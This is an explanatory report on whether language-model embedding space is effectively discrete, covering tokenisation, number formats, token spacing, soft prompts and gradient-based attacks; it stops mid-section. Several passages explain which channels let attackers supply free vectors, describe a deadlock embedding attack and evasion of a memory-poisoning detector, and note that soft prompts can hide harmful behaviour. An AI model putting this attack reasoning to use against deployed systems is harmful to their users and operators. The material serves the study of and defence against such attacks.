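# Whether the token-embedding space of language models is effectively discrete, and what that means for gradient-based attacks

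## Tokens, embedding vectors, number formats and gradients

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. The network converts the text into vectors, which are lists of numbers such as 0.0137 or −0.221, and turns these into other vectors through long chains of multiplication and addition. One can use calculus to compute how the output would change if a single input number rose by a tiny amount, and then move that number in whichever direction helps. Attacks on image classifiers often work this way. A person typing into a chat window, however, can only swap one piece of text for another, and each swap replaces thousands of numbers at once with a different fixed set.

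The network treats its input as continuous vectors, but a user can only enter tokens from a fixed list. *Ember* (Shah, 2026) describes language models as continuous programs over discrete symbols, with a table of vectors as the interface between the two. Whether the embedding space is effectively discrete matters for security because an attacker can easily follow gradients when any input vector is allowed, but this is harder when every input must come from the list.

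### From a sentence to vectors

*Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) defines a token as the smallest unit of text that a language model processes. It may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. A separate program, the tokeniser, splits text into tokens from a vocabulary of size V and replaces each with its number in that vocabulary. In an example from the explanatory post *LLM Basics*, the tokeniser of OPT-125m, a small Meta model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, splits " The cat went up the stairs." into seven tokens, numbered 20, 4758, 439, 62, 5, 16745 and 4. Most tokens include the space before the word, and capitalisation matters, so " The" is number 20 and " the" is number 5. Another model's tokeniser would assign different numbers and might split the sentence differently.

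The model then uses each number to pick a row from its embedding table, a matrix with V rows and d columns. Row 4758 is the token embedding of " cat". Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) describe an equivalent method, which is to write the token as a one-hot vector (a list of V numbers, all zero except for a one at the token's index) and multiply it by the table. In practice, models look up the row directly, because nearly all of the multiplication would be by zero. But the multiplication also works when the list holds fractions instead of a single one, and some attacks exploit that.

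Qwen3.8-27B is a current model whose weights anyone can download. The model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists 248,320 rows in the embedding table, d = 5,120 and 64 layers. The card marks the row count as padded, meaning that spare rows were added to reach a convenient size, so the usable vocabulary is slightly smaller. The table holds about 1.27 billion numbers. DeepSeek-V4, another open model, has a smaller table: the default settings in NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.deepseek_v4.config* are 129,280 tokens and a width of 4,096. If Qwen's tokeniser also cut the cat sentence into seven tokens, the network would receive 7 × 5,120 = 35,840 numbers, all determined by which seven tokens were chosen from the vocabulary.

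*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes a common design for the first layer. The layer normalises the vector at each position by subtracting the mean of the vector's entries and dividing by their standard deviation. An attention step then mixes in information from earlier positions, and the layer adds the result to the original vector. The layer then normalises this sum, passes it through a small network that works on each position separately (the feedforward layer), and adds the output back to the sum. The final vector again has length d and goes to the next layer. Qwen3.8-27B differs a little in that three of every four layers, including the first, use Gated DeltaNet in place of standard attention.

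All these operations work on any vector of length d, and none checks whether the vector is a row of the table. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can skip the lookup and pass the first layer a vector halfway between the embeddings of " cat" and " stairs", and the network will compute an output as usual. A free vector is an input vector that need not equal any token embedding.

### Loss, gradient and one step

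To push a model towards a chosen output, an attacker first needs a number that measures how far off the output is. That number is the loss. The usual choice, which *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) also uses, is the negative log-likelihood of a target continuation:

L(x) = −Σₖ log p(yₖ | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

x stands for the input vectors and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the target. The model computes each target token's probability given x and the target tokens before it. Suppose the target has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities 0.5 and 0.1. The loss is 0.69 + 2.30, or about 3.0. If a change to the input raises the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.33.

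The gradient of the loss with respect to an input vector is a list of d numbers, one per coordinate, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that coordinate rises. A single backward pass through the network computes this gradient at every position, giving all 35,840 rates for the cat sentence. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, including the embedding table, to change the weights, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input. A gradient-based attack uses the input gradient to search for an input that produces a chosen output. It is an embedding attack if it changes the vectors directly, and a token attack if its result has to be a sequence of real tokens.

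A toy case shows where the trouble starts. Let d = 2 and let the vocabulary have four tokens:

- A = (1.0, 0.2)
- B = (0.3, 0.9)
- C = (−0.8, 0.5)
- D = (−0.2, −1.0)

The input is A, and the gradient there is g = (0.5, −0.3). Gradient descent moves against the gradient by a step size η, say 0.1:

x′ = x − ηg = (1.0, 0.2) − (0.05, −0.03) = (0.95, 0.23)

A small enough step lowers the loss, as intended, but the new point, (0.95, 0.23), is not in the table. To land on B, the step would have to equal the difference between A and B exactly, in both coordinates. The gradient's calculation doesn't use the other rows of the table, so it would point from A to B only by chance. With 5,120 coordinates to match, an accidental hit is effectively impossible.

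Rounding the new vector to the nearest token undoes the step. The vector lies 0.06 from A and 0.93 from B, so rounding returns A. If the gradient stayed the same, it would take nine such steps for B to become the nearest token, at (0.55, 0.47), which is still 0.50 from B. The gradient at A describes the loss only near A, so the loss at B could be lower or higher than the loss at A. The rounding gap is the increase in loss when optimised vectors are replaced with real tokens.

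Real models show the same pattern for small perturbations. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) added perturbations to the embeddings of input text, then used cosine similarity (which compares the angle between vectors) to find the token nearest to each perturbed vector. In every task, the perturbations moved the vectors but did not change the nearest token for any of them. The check only covered perturbations of the size the method used, and larger ones may well move a vector closer to a different token.

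The obstacle also arises in privacy research on gradient inversion, where an observer sees the gradients that a participant sends during shared training and tries to reconstruct the participant's data from them. *TIGER* (2026) explains that with images, the observer can adjust a dummy input directly until its gradients match the ones sent. Vectors adjusted to reconstruct text must still become valid tokens, and the number of combinations grows with the vocabulary and the length of the text.

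### How computers store the numbers

So far the coordinates have been ordinary real numbers. A computer gives each one a fixed number of bits and can hold only finitely many values. The usual scheme is floating point, which divides the bits into three parts. The sign S takes one bit. The exponent E sets the scale as a power of two. The mantissa M, with m bits, picks one of 2ᵐ evenly spaced values between that power of two and the next. For the small formats now common in AI hardware, Darvish Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023), in *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification*, give the value as

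v = (−1)^S × 2^(E − bias) × (1 + M/2ᵐ)

where the bias is a constant that lets the scale go below one. (When E is zero a slightly different rule applies, so that the format can represent zero itself.)

E4M3 is an 8-bit number format named for its four exponent bits and three mantissa bits. Its two values nearest to 0.1 are 0.09375 and 0.1015625, so the computer stores 0.1 as 0.1015625, the closer one. The 16-bit format bfloat16 stores 0.1 as about 0.1001.

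| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Relative spacing just above a power of two | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | 0.000012% | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| float16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 0.098% | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 0.78% | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| 8-bit E4M3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 12.5% | 448 |
| 8-bit E5M2 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 25% | 57,344 |
| 4-bit E2M1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 6 |

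The gap between neighbouring floating-point values is roughly proportional to their magnitude, so it is smallest near zero. With a fixed number of bits, a wider range means coarser spacing. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) recommends E4M3 for weights and the vectors passed between layers, and E5M2, which has a wider range, for gradients.

Two machines using the same number format can store different values when an input is outside the format's range. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats with test cases, found that one implementation of E4M3 turns an input of 1,000 into 448, the largest value available, while another turns it into an error code. The specification allows both. This hardly matters for embeddings unless their values are enormous.

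The 4-bit format can represent only 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6, so on its own it would round a number like 0.1 to 0. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues therefore specify blocks of 32 numbers that share one 8-bit scale, a power of two that multiplies every number in the block. With a scale of 1/64, the nonzero values range in magnitude from about 0.008 to about 0.094. Including the scale, each number takes 4.25 bits.

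Four-bit storage is used in practice. The loading code in *deepseek v4*, part of the popular model-running program vLLM, assumes it by default for DeepSeek-V4's expert weights (experts are sub-networks, only a few of which process any given token). This default doesn't show how many bits the embedding table uses.

### Three meanings of "discrete"

People who call the embedding space discrete may have any of three claims in mind.

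**Text can reach only V points in embedding space at each position.** This holds for every model that takes its text through an embedding table, whatever values the table contains. These V points are the token grid. The number of possible inputs is finite but can be very large, since seven positions with Qwen's table allow roughly 6 × 10³⁷ different inputs.

**The stored numbers lie on a finite grid**, as they do on every digital computer, so what matters is how fine the grid is. A 16-bit format has 65,536 bit patterns per coordinate, which gives 2⁸¹⁹²⁰ patterns for a vector of 5,120 coordinates. Four bits per coordinate still give 2²⁰⁴⁸⁰, before counting the shared scales. Qwen's token grid has fewer than 2¹⁸ points. The four-bit number grid is therefore much coarser than the 16-bit one but still far denser than the token grid. Rounding error could still spoil a gradient search, and we can't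 tell from these counts whether it does.

One claim about the model's behaviour is that it responds to a vector between tokens as it would to the nearest token. A token's nearest-token region is the set of all vectors closer to its embedding than to any other token embedding. If the claim were strictly true, the output would change only at the borders between these regions. The input gradient would then be zero almost everywhere, so it could not guide an attack.

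The three claims are independent. On a hypothetical machine with exact real numbers, text would still reach only V points, so the first claim would hold and the second would fail. If a model began by replacing every incoming vector with the nearest row of the embedding matrix, the third claim would hold in float32 as well as in four bits. An ordinary transformer has no such step. Training might in principle produce something similar, but experiments would have to show whether it does, and the answer depends partly on how far apart the tokens lie.

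The third claim also depends on what "nearest" means. *LLM Basics* argues that token vectors are better understood as directions with a size than as points in space. One reason it gives is that the model scores candidate output tokens by dot products rather than straight-line distance. The other is that normalisation removes a vector's length before the attention and feedforward steps. In the discussion under the post, one commenter called normalisation the main reason and persuaded another, who had at first put more weight on the training loss. With normalisation, doubling the length of an input vector would barely change what the first attention step receives, even if it moved the vector far from its token. The length still has some effect, because the layer adds its result to the unnormalised vector. Models are therefore insensitive to some differences between input vectors, but this is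 different from snapping to the nearest token.

### What an attacker can supply

The first claim is decisive for an attacker who can send only text. A chat service or an API that accepts strings applies its own tokeniser and embedding table, so the attacker has V choices per position. The attacker can never send the model a vector that lies between token embeddings, regardless of how the model would respond to one.

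Anyone who downloads an open-weights model, such as Qwen3.8-27B, can feed any vectors they like into its first layer. Images give an attacker partial control over the vectors. Qwen3.8-27B has a vision encoder, a network that converts pictures into vectors that the language model processes alongside text. An attacker who submits a picture can adjust those vectors by changing the pixels, in much finer steps than a choice of words allows, but can only produce vectors that the encoder can output.

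In retrieval systems, which search a store of documents and add the results to the prompt, an attacker's access depends on the design. Usually the system uses the stored vectors only for the search and gives the language model the retrieved text, so an attacker who plants a document can supply only tokens. Some designs pass stored vectors straight into the model, so an attacker who can write to the store can supply vectors directly.

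An attacker with a full copy of a model can compute its gradients but may still have to send the attack as text to someone else's server, where they can't submit arbitrary vectors. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports an optimised input vector that could keep a reasoning model generating until it hit the limit of 4,000 tokens. The effect consistently disappeared when the researchers replaced such vectors with their nearest tokens, and they concluded that this rounding moved the input too far for the attack to work. Nearest-token rounding is about the crudest way to turn vectors back into text, so the failure does not rule out better methods.

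*MEMSAD* (2026) studies attackers who plant entries in an agent's retrieval memory, and compares the computation they need with free vectors and with real tokens. An attacker with free vectors can find in polynomial time the smallest change that evades the paper's detector, at least within a region of the input space where the same units of the network stay active. *MEMSAD* argues that if the entry must consist of real tokens, the task includes the closest vector problem (finding the point of a regular lattice nearest to a given target), which is NP-hard, so no known fast method solves every case. The difficulty comes from choosing many tokens jointly, since finding the nearest token to a single vector takes only V comparisons, one for each token in the vocabulary. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so an attacker who needs only a working token sequence, not the best one, may have a much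 easier time.

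## How far apart tokens lie, and how models respond to vectors between them

Language models respond to the exact vector they receive, not to the nearest token. Moving a token's vector can change the model's answer completely while the vector stays closest to that token, and a vector partway between two tokens can produce an answer that neither token would. Tokens lie far apart compared with the distance an optimiser needs to move a vector to change the answer, so rounding the result to the nearest token often returns the token the search started from.

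### Distances between token embeddings

The length of a vector, also called its norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Lengths are hard to compare between models because each model has its own scale. *LatentLens* (2026), a study of how language models process images, found that the largest image vectors in OLMo-7B had entries about 100 times smaller than those in LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2-7B. Cosine similarity does not depend on scale. It is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

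*LLaCO* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarities between input embeddings in eight open models, comparing 4,096 sampled tokens from each model with the rest of its usable vocabulary. Random pairs of tokens were nearly orthogonal. Their average similarity was between 0.016 and 0.030, depending on the model, and in every model at least 94.8% of pairs had a similarity within 0.1 of zero. Most tokens were far even from their nearest neighbour.

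| Model | Average similarity to nearest token | Distance at that similarity | Similarity to nearest token, 99th percentile | Distance at that similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.23 | 1.24 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.34 | 1.15 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-8B | 0.35 | 1.14 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 0.43 | 1.07 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B-Instruct | 0.49 | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

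The distances assume that every embedding has length 1, so two vectors with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two random tokens are about 1.40 apart, and a token's nearest neighbor is about 1.15 away. The nearest token is not much closer than a random one because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a whole vocabulary of vectors at nearly right angles to one another.

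Some tokens have close neighbours. In Moonlight, the average token has about 12 others with a similarity above 0.3, while in Qwen3-8B it has fewer than one. Jia and colleagues left out special tokens and rows the tokeniser never uses, so the tables may contain closer pairs. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) plotted the distances between all pairs of vocabulary vectors and found that Pythia's fall in a narrow band, whereas Llama's extend down to zero. Some of Llama's vectors must therefore nearly coincide. But many models use a second table to score output tokens, so this doesn't establish that two usable input tokens coincide.

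### Leaving a nearest-token region

Two neighbouring regions meet at a flat border halfway between their tokens, at right angles to the line that joins them. The shortest way from a token out of its region is straight towards its nearest neighbour, for half the distance between the two. For a typical token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that is about 0.58 times the length of the token's embedding, if the two embeddings are equally long. Moving parallel to the border brings the vector no closer to it. In the earlier two-dimensional example, nine small steps took the vector from A's region into B's, but only because the steps happened to point almost straight at B, with a cosine similarity of 0.97.

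In high dimensions, a random step is very unlikely to point almost directly at a given neighbouring token. The cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√d in size, or 1/64 when d = 4,096. A random step of length 1 therefore typically moves the vector only about 1/64 of a unit towards or away from that neighbour.

On the other hand, there are many neighbours, and the vector leaves its region as soon as any one of them is nearer. Jia and colleagues worked out how much random noise this takes. Suppose all tokens have length n and lie at right angles, and add noise of length s to one of them. Another token becomes the nearest when the noise has a larger component along that token than along the original, by more than n. Each component is typically about s/64 in size. Among roughly 130,000 competitors, the largest is about 4.44 times that. Half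 of the tokens should therefore lose first place when

4.44 × s/64 = n, or s ≈ 14.4n

They then checked the result on the real embeddings of Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-8B, using 4,096 tokens with 128 random noise vectors each. Half of the tokens no longer ranked first when the noise was 14.2 times as long as the embedding. The threshold grows with the square root of d. It falls only slowly as the vocabulary grows, because doubling the number of competing tokens barely raises the largest component among them.

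With that much noise, the vector has a cosine similarity of only about 0.07 with its original token, which means it is nearly all noise. The original token is still the nearest token half of the time. So a vector's nearest token can be barely similar to it, and only slightly closer than every other token.

If a typical Nemotron token's embedding moves straight towards its nearest neighbour, that neighbour becomes the nearest token after a distance of about 0.57 times the embedding's length. Random noise has to be about 25 times larger to change the nearest token. A gradient search should fall somewhere between these two cases, because it doesn't move at random but the gradient takes no account of where the other tokens are. The continual-learning experiments described earlier, in which small perturbations changed no nearest tokens, are consistent with this.

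These figures rank tokens by direction. Ranking by straight-line distance can give a different answer when a vector shrinks. Suppose one token has length 1 and another, at right angles to it, has length 0.8. If we scale the first token's vector down without turning it, it becomes closer to the second token than to its own once it falls below 18% of its original length. Jia and colleagues call this spurious overtaking, because there is no noise and the vector still points exactly at its own token. Direction is probably the better guide to what the network receives, since normalisation removes most of the effect of length.

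### Irregular neighbourhoods

The figures so far are averages, and the surroundings of individual tokens vary. Many methods for analysing embeddings assume that tokens lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, much as towns lie on the two-dimensional surface of a three-dimensional Earth. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this assumption token by token in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*. Their null hypothesis, which the data can contradict but never confirm, is that a given token's neighbourhood is smooth and not sharply curved.

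The test measures how the number of tokens within a radius r of a chosen token grows with r. Doubling the radius doubles the count on a line and quadruples it on a flat surface, and in general the count grows as r to the power of the dimension. For a smooth neighbourhood, plotting the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r therefore gives a straight line whose slope is the dimension. The test rejects the manifold hypothesis for that token if the slope shows a statistically significant change at some radius.

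Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser hypothesis, which allows the dimension to fall as the radius grows. They call this structure a fibre bundle. On a long, narrow strip of paper, for example, a small circle of radius r covers an area proportional to r², but once the circle is wider than the strip, the area it covers grows only in proportion to r. They reject the hypothesis if the slope increases significantly with radius.

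| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens where the manifold hypothesis fails | Fibre-bundle failures, smaller radii | Fibre-bundle failures, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

All four models date from before 2025. The irregular tokens include "chemist", "laughable" and "Disney" in GPT2, "clojure" in Llemma7B, "ember" and "monitor" in Mistral7B, and "psychotic" in Pythia6.9B. Robinson and colleagues suspect that tokens with several meanings cause some of the irregularities. For example, "monitor" can be a noun or a verb, and the fragment "aunder" becomes "launder", which can refer to clothes or money. This explanation may be right, although many ambiguous words passed the test.

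A token fails the test when its p-value is below 0.001, meaning that a smooth neighbourhood would produce such a large change of slope less than once in a thousand times. The paper describes its smallest p-values as accounting for the large number of tests. If the p-values were unadjusted, we would expect about 50 failures in GPT2 by chance, against the 68 reported, and about 32 in Llemma7B, against 33. Even then, the strongest failure in each model would be too extreme to be chance, because multiplying its p-value by the size of the vocabulary still gives less than 0.01. Each model therefore has at least one irregular token, but the exact count is less certain.

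The estimated dimensions are further evidence against a single smooth surface, because a connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere and the estimates vary widely between tokens. At small radii, the middle half of Mistral7B's tokens have estimates between 9 and 220, and the middle half of GPT2's have estimates between 20 and 531.

Robinson and colleagues infer that prompts containing irregular tokens will give unstable outputs, but they did not measure outputs. They base this on a theorem about when a typical transformer's output preserves the structure of the token set. The theorem applies only if one collects enough output tokens, at least 97 for Mistral7B and 217 for Pythia6.9B with a full context window. GPT2 and Llemma7B do not meet its conditions when dimensions are estimated at small radii.

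Most neighbourhoods may be more orderly than these failures suggest. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) approximated each token embedding as a weighted sum of its nearest neighbours, and found that for most tokens the weights were very similar across language models. This is compatible with the manifold test results, because the test failed at only about one token in 700 to 1,000. However, Robinson and colleagues found that Llemma7B and Mistral7B have different irregular tokens, even though they share a vocabulary.

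In an irregular neighbourhood, the arrangement of tokens at one distance may be a poor guide for an attacker to the arrangement slightly further out. This doesn't imply that the model's output jumps there, because the test measures only where the tokens are, not how the network responds to the space between them. Robinson and colleagues treat the transformer as a continuous function in that space.

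### Changing the answer without changing the nearest token

In an informal experiment, a single author directly tested how a model responds to vectors between tokens, using ModernBERT-large, a December 2024 model that fills in blanks. For "The animal that says bark is a ____", the model's top prediction is "dog". The author recorded the model's prediction for the same sentence with "neigh" in place of "bark", then used gradient descent to adjust the input vectors of the "bark" sentence until the two predictions matched.

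The prediction reached the target quickly. The embeddings of " bark" and " neigh" are about 2.5 apart, so the border between them is about 1.25 from " bark". After 500 steps, the " bark" vector had moved only about 0.8, and " bark" was still its nearest token by both cosine similarity and straight-line distance, as it was after 10,000 steps. The vector had moved more towards " neigh" than towards any other token, but the cosine similarity between its path and the direction to " neigh" was only about 0.3, so it had covered about a fifth of the distance to the border.

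A model that snapped to the nearest token could not behave like this, because the optimiser would have had no gradient to follow.

The author chose " bark" because it made a neat story, but it was something of an outlier among 64 examples. In the other examples too, the vectors soon stopped moving far while the difference between the prediction and the target approached zero. The author then replaced all the input vectors with random points drawn from an ellipsoid fitted to the model's embeddings, and ran the optimiser again. It reached the target every time, and no vector's nearest token changed.

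The one difference with Llama-3.2-1B was that optimising the vectors changed their nearest tokens, and the new tokens were nonsense. The author prepared 64 sequences of random vectors and optimised each until the model predicted what it would after "The animal that says 'neigh' is a". The average difference between the predictions and the target fell close to zero in fewer than 1,000 steps. Nearly all the coordinates moved by less than 0.02, and the vectors travelled a short distance compared with the typical gap between tokens.

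The author could not explain the change. One likely cause is the starting point. A vector that starts on a token has a large margin, since its distance to that token is zero and every other token is far away. A random vector is about equally far from thousands of tokens, so a tiny movement can change which one is nearest. This can't be the full explanation, because ModernBERT-large also started from random vectors in one run, and the nearest tokens stayed the same.

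The work is informal and tests only two small models on short inputs and simple targets. The runs fall well short of establishing its broader conjecture, that inputs with nearly zero loss form a vast connected set that passes close to every starting point. But one clear counterexample is enough for the narrower question of snapping, and ModernBERT-large provides one.

### Between "apples" and "bananas"

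Optimised vectors are a special case, because the optimiser selects them for their effect. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) instead gave models unoptimised vectors, taken from the straight line between the embeddings of two related words, such as "apples" and "bananas". The six models, all released in 2023 or 2024, were Llama2-13B-Chat, Llama3-8B, Phi-3-Medium, Gemma-1-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

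When asked whether the mixture was red, Llama3-8B's answer moved smoothly from "yes" at the apple end to "no" at the banana end. Its answer to whether the mixture was a fruit was "yes" throughout. When Marro and colleagues asked the models to repeat the word, the only likely responses related to apples and bananas, so the intermediate vectors did not happen to match some third token. Mixtures of "cats" and "dogs" gave similar results. The model treated every mixture as an animal, but its answer to whether the mixture meowed depended on the position along the line.

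They measured smoothness on 50 pairs of objects with four yes-or-no questions per pair, using only those where both versions had the same number of tokens. They divided each line into 40 steps. For each question, they took the steepest change in the output along the line and divided it by the output's total range. A steady change would score 1, and a sudden switch at a border would score about 40, the maximum for 40 steps. The average was 6.2, with model averages from 5.0 for Llama3-8B to 9.3 for Phi-3-Medium. At its steepest, the output changes fast enough to cover its whole range in about a sixth of the line. The output favors one side or the other for much of the line, but the change between them is gradual.

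The outputs along the line were not always a blend of those at the two ends. In about 21% of cases, the probability of "yes" or "no" was, at some point on the line, at least five percentage points higher or lower than at either end. The share was 32% for Llama3-8B and under 10% for Gemma-2-9B. When asked for the most common colour of the apple-banana mixture, Llama 3, Gemma 1 and Mistral answered "green" in the middle of the line, and Gemma 2 did so partially.

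Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that the models contain knowledge of a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow. But "green" may simply be a reasonable second answer to each question, since apples and unripe bananas are both often green. It would then come first once the mixture had weakened "red" and "yellow". Under either explanation, the models respond in an orderly way to a vector that no text could have produced. The answer is a colour that some fruit has, and the sentence remains grammatical.

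The experiment covers a small and favourable part of the space. If two embeddings have equal length and lie at right angles, their midpoint has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, far above the 0.34 between a typical token and its nearest neighbour in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. We might expect a sensible response at the midpoint because it still closely resembles both words, and the words were related. Neither reason applies to a random vector.

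Marro and colleagues also varied what they call a token's duration. They did this by changing the weight that attention gives the token and the spacing of positions, which a person who can send only text cannot do. When given the word "apple" four times with shortened durations, Llama3-8B counted one, two, three or four fruits, depending on how short the durations were. Over 200 counting questions, the models gave on average 2.9 times as many different answers as they would have if duration made no difference. Token positions are normally whole numbers, but the models' responses vary continuously with duration too.

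### Soft prompts and their nearest tokens

Research on soft prompts shows that we cannot interpret an optimised input by rounding each free vector to its nearest token. A soft prompt is a short sequence of free vectors placed alongside the user's text. Developers leave the model unchanged and train these vectors by gradient descent to make it perform a task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative.

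Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, set out to make the nearest text as misleading as possible. They used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. They chose 62 pieces of text that had nothing to do with the task: 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a training corpus. For each one, they started the soft prompt at the embeddings of that text and trained it to minimise

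task loss + γ × squared distance from the text's embeddings

The constant γ sets how strongly training pulls the vectors back to the text. Setting it to zero leaves the vectors unconstrained, while a large value keeps them close to the text but worsens performance on the task. Khashabi and colleagues found that 0.01 was a reasonable compromise for all five of their datasets.

With that setting, the nearest tokens usually reproduced the irrelevant text with at most about one word wrong, and accuracy fell by less than 2% relative to unrestricted soft prompts. On one set of film reviews, average accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9%. On another, with five possible ratings, unrestricted prompts averaged 50.3%, while a prompt that rounded exactly to a line of C++ code for keeping a number within limits scored 50.5%. Of the five datasets, the results were worst on one for classifying questions, where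 the text matched less well and accuracy fell by 2.3%.

Khashabi and colleagues then trained prompts that rounded to correct descriptions of the task. These fell short of unrestricted prompts by about 1.5% on average, as did the prompts that rounded to irrelevant text. So the training got its results from small displacements around the tokens, and the meaning of the tokens contributed little or nothing.

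With a prompt of only four tokens, it was hard to both solve the task and match the target text, and the overlap with that text stayed below 60%. With 14 or more tokens, the two goals conflicted little. On the film reviews, the loss of accuracy shrank with model size, from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to 0.2% in the largest (1.5 billion). If that trend continued, the nearest text would be even less informative in today's models, but four sizes of one old model family are weak evidence for extrapolating that far.

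Khashabi and colleagues explain the result partly by counting. Each token has one embedding, but infinitely many vectors round to it. A deep network can also amplify small differences in its input over many layers, so even a narrow region contains vectors with very different effects. (How many different outputs one vector can control is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

These experiments defined the "nearest" token as the one with the highest dot product, which differs slightly from the definition used here. A dot product depends on length as well as direction. If one embedding points the same way as another but is half as long, the longer one has the higher dot product wherever both are positive, including at the shorter one's own position. The nearest token is probably still a poor guide under ordinary distance, since the training penalty used that distance and so kept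 the vectors close to the text by that measure too.

Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) found the same thing in image models. In *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, they trained 4,800 word vectors for 40 visual concepts, using the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, an object detector and an image classifier. All three models read their prompts through a text encoder. One vector whose nearest word embedding was "cat" made Stable Diffusion draw a vase. Vectors near unrelated words worked about as well as vectors near related ones. The displacement of a vector from the word where its training started mainly affected the last layers of the text encoder. It was also specific to that word and model, so an attacker could not expect the same displacement to work with another word or another model.

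Anyone who installs a soft prompt made by someone else therefore can't rely on its nearest text to learn what it does. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a prompt for ranking job applicants and shows customers its nearest text, which describes a fair procedure. The prompt could still discriminate against a minority group, with no sign of this in the text.

*Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*, a 2023 workshop paper by Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues, reports that soft prompts occupy regions of the embedding space distinct from those that contain natural language, and argues that comparing them directly with text may therefore mislead. Khashabi and colleagues' vectors stayed close to text, but they started on text and had a penalty for leaving it. The two findings are compatible if solutions exist both near tokens and far from them. The training method would then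 determine which kind is found. Bailey and colleagues also suggest that prompts nobody can interpret could give attackers a way to manipulate a deployed model.

### Continuous everywhere, meaningful in places

In exact arithmetic, an ordinary transformer's output probabilities vary continuously with its input vectors, because every step in the calculation does. Rounding errors break this variation into very small steps, which the next section discusses. A continuous output could still be almost flat in the region around each token and very steep at the borders. The smoothness measurements by Marro and colleagues are evidence against this for points between related words, and the " bark" experiment is evidence against it for points close to a token.

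Whether the response is meaningful depends on where the vector is and how it was produced. Mixtures of related words mostly produce answers that make sense for one word, the other or both. Vectors found by optimisation produce the target output, which often has no connection to the nearest text. Most of the space lies far from every token. Text-only training gives no reason to expect sensible responses there, and these experiments hardly sample it.

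Training can teach a model to use vectors very far from any token embedding, such as the image vectors that some models process alongside text. *LatentLens* compared image and text vectors in nine combinations of three language models and three vision encoders. The image vectors were longer in all nine, often by a factor of 10 to 100. The extra length came from larger values across all 3,584 to 4,096 coordinates, not from a few extreme ones. The models can still use these vectors to answer questions about pictures, because their training included such inputs. An attacker who can supply arbitrary vectors can therefore expect a usable gradient even far from any vector that text can produce.

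## Whether low numeric precision makes the space discrete

A computer that rounds its numbers can represent only finitely many input vectors, so a model running on it responds to its input in steps. These steps don't correspond to tokens, and even in a 4-bit format, the nearest representable vector is usually much closer than the nearest token. Gradient searches still work because the software that computes gradients ignores the rounding. However, rounding can erase very small updates, and it can change the model's answer when two output tokens are nearly tied.

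### Counting representable vectors

The earlier count for Qwen's table follows from the general rule that d numbers of p bits each give at most 2^(dp) vectors. With d = 4,096 and p = 4, the maximum is 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ vectors, compared with about 2¹⁷ tokens in a vocabulary of 130,000. The 4-bit format E2M1 has two codes for zero, so it has only 15 distinct values and gives about 2¹⁶⁰⁰³ vectors, before counting the scales that blocks of numbers share.

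If the nearest-token regions divided the 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ vectors equally, each would contain 2¹⁶³⁶⁷ of them. Even a format with one bit per coordinate would allow 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ vectors. To allow only as many vectors as there are tokens, a format would have to encode each whole vector in 17 bits, or one bit for every 241 coordinates.

Storing the embedding table in fewer bits moves each row slightly, but it reduces the number of points that text can reach only if two rows round to the same values in all 4,096 coordinates.

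The count is large mainly because there are many coordinates, each with only 15 or 16 values. An attacker needs a representable vector close to the one the search found, so the distance to the nearest representable vector matters more than the count.

### How far rounding moves a vector

Wong, Sun and Sinha (2026), in *Induced Numerical Instability*, give the standard bound. Rounding multiplies each coordinate by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε depends on the format. No coordinate moves by more than ε times its own size, so squaring and adding the movements gives

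‖rounded x − x‖ ≤ ε‖x‖

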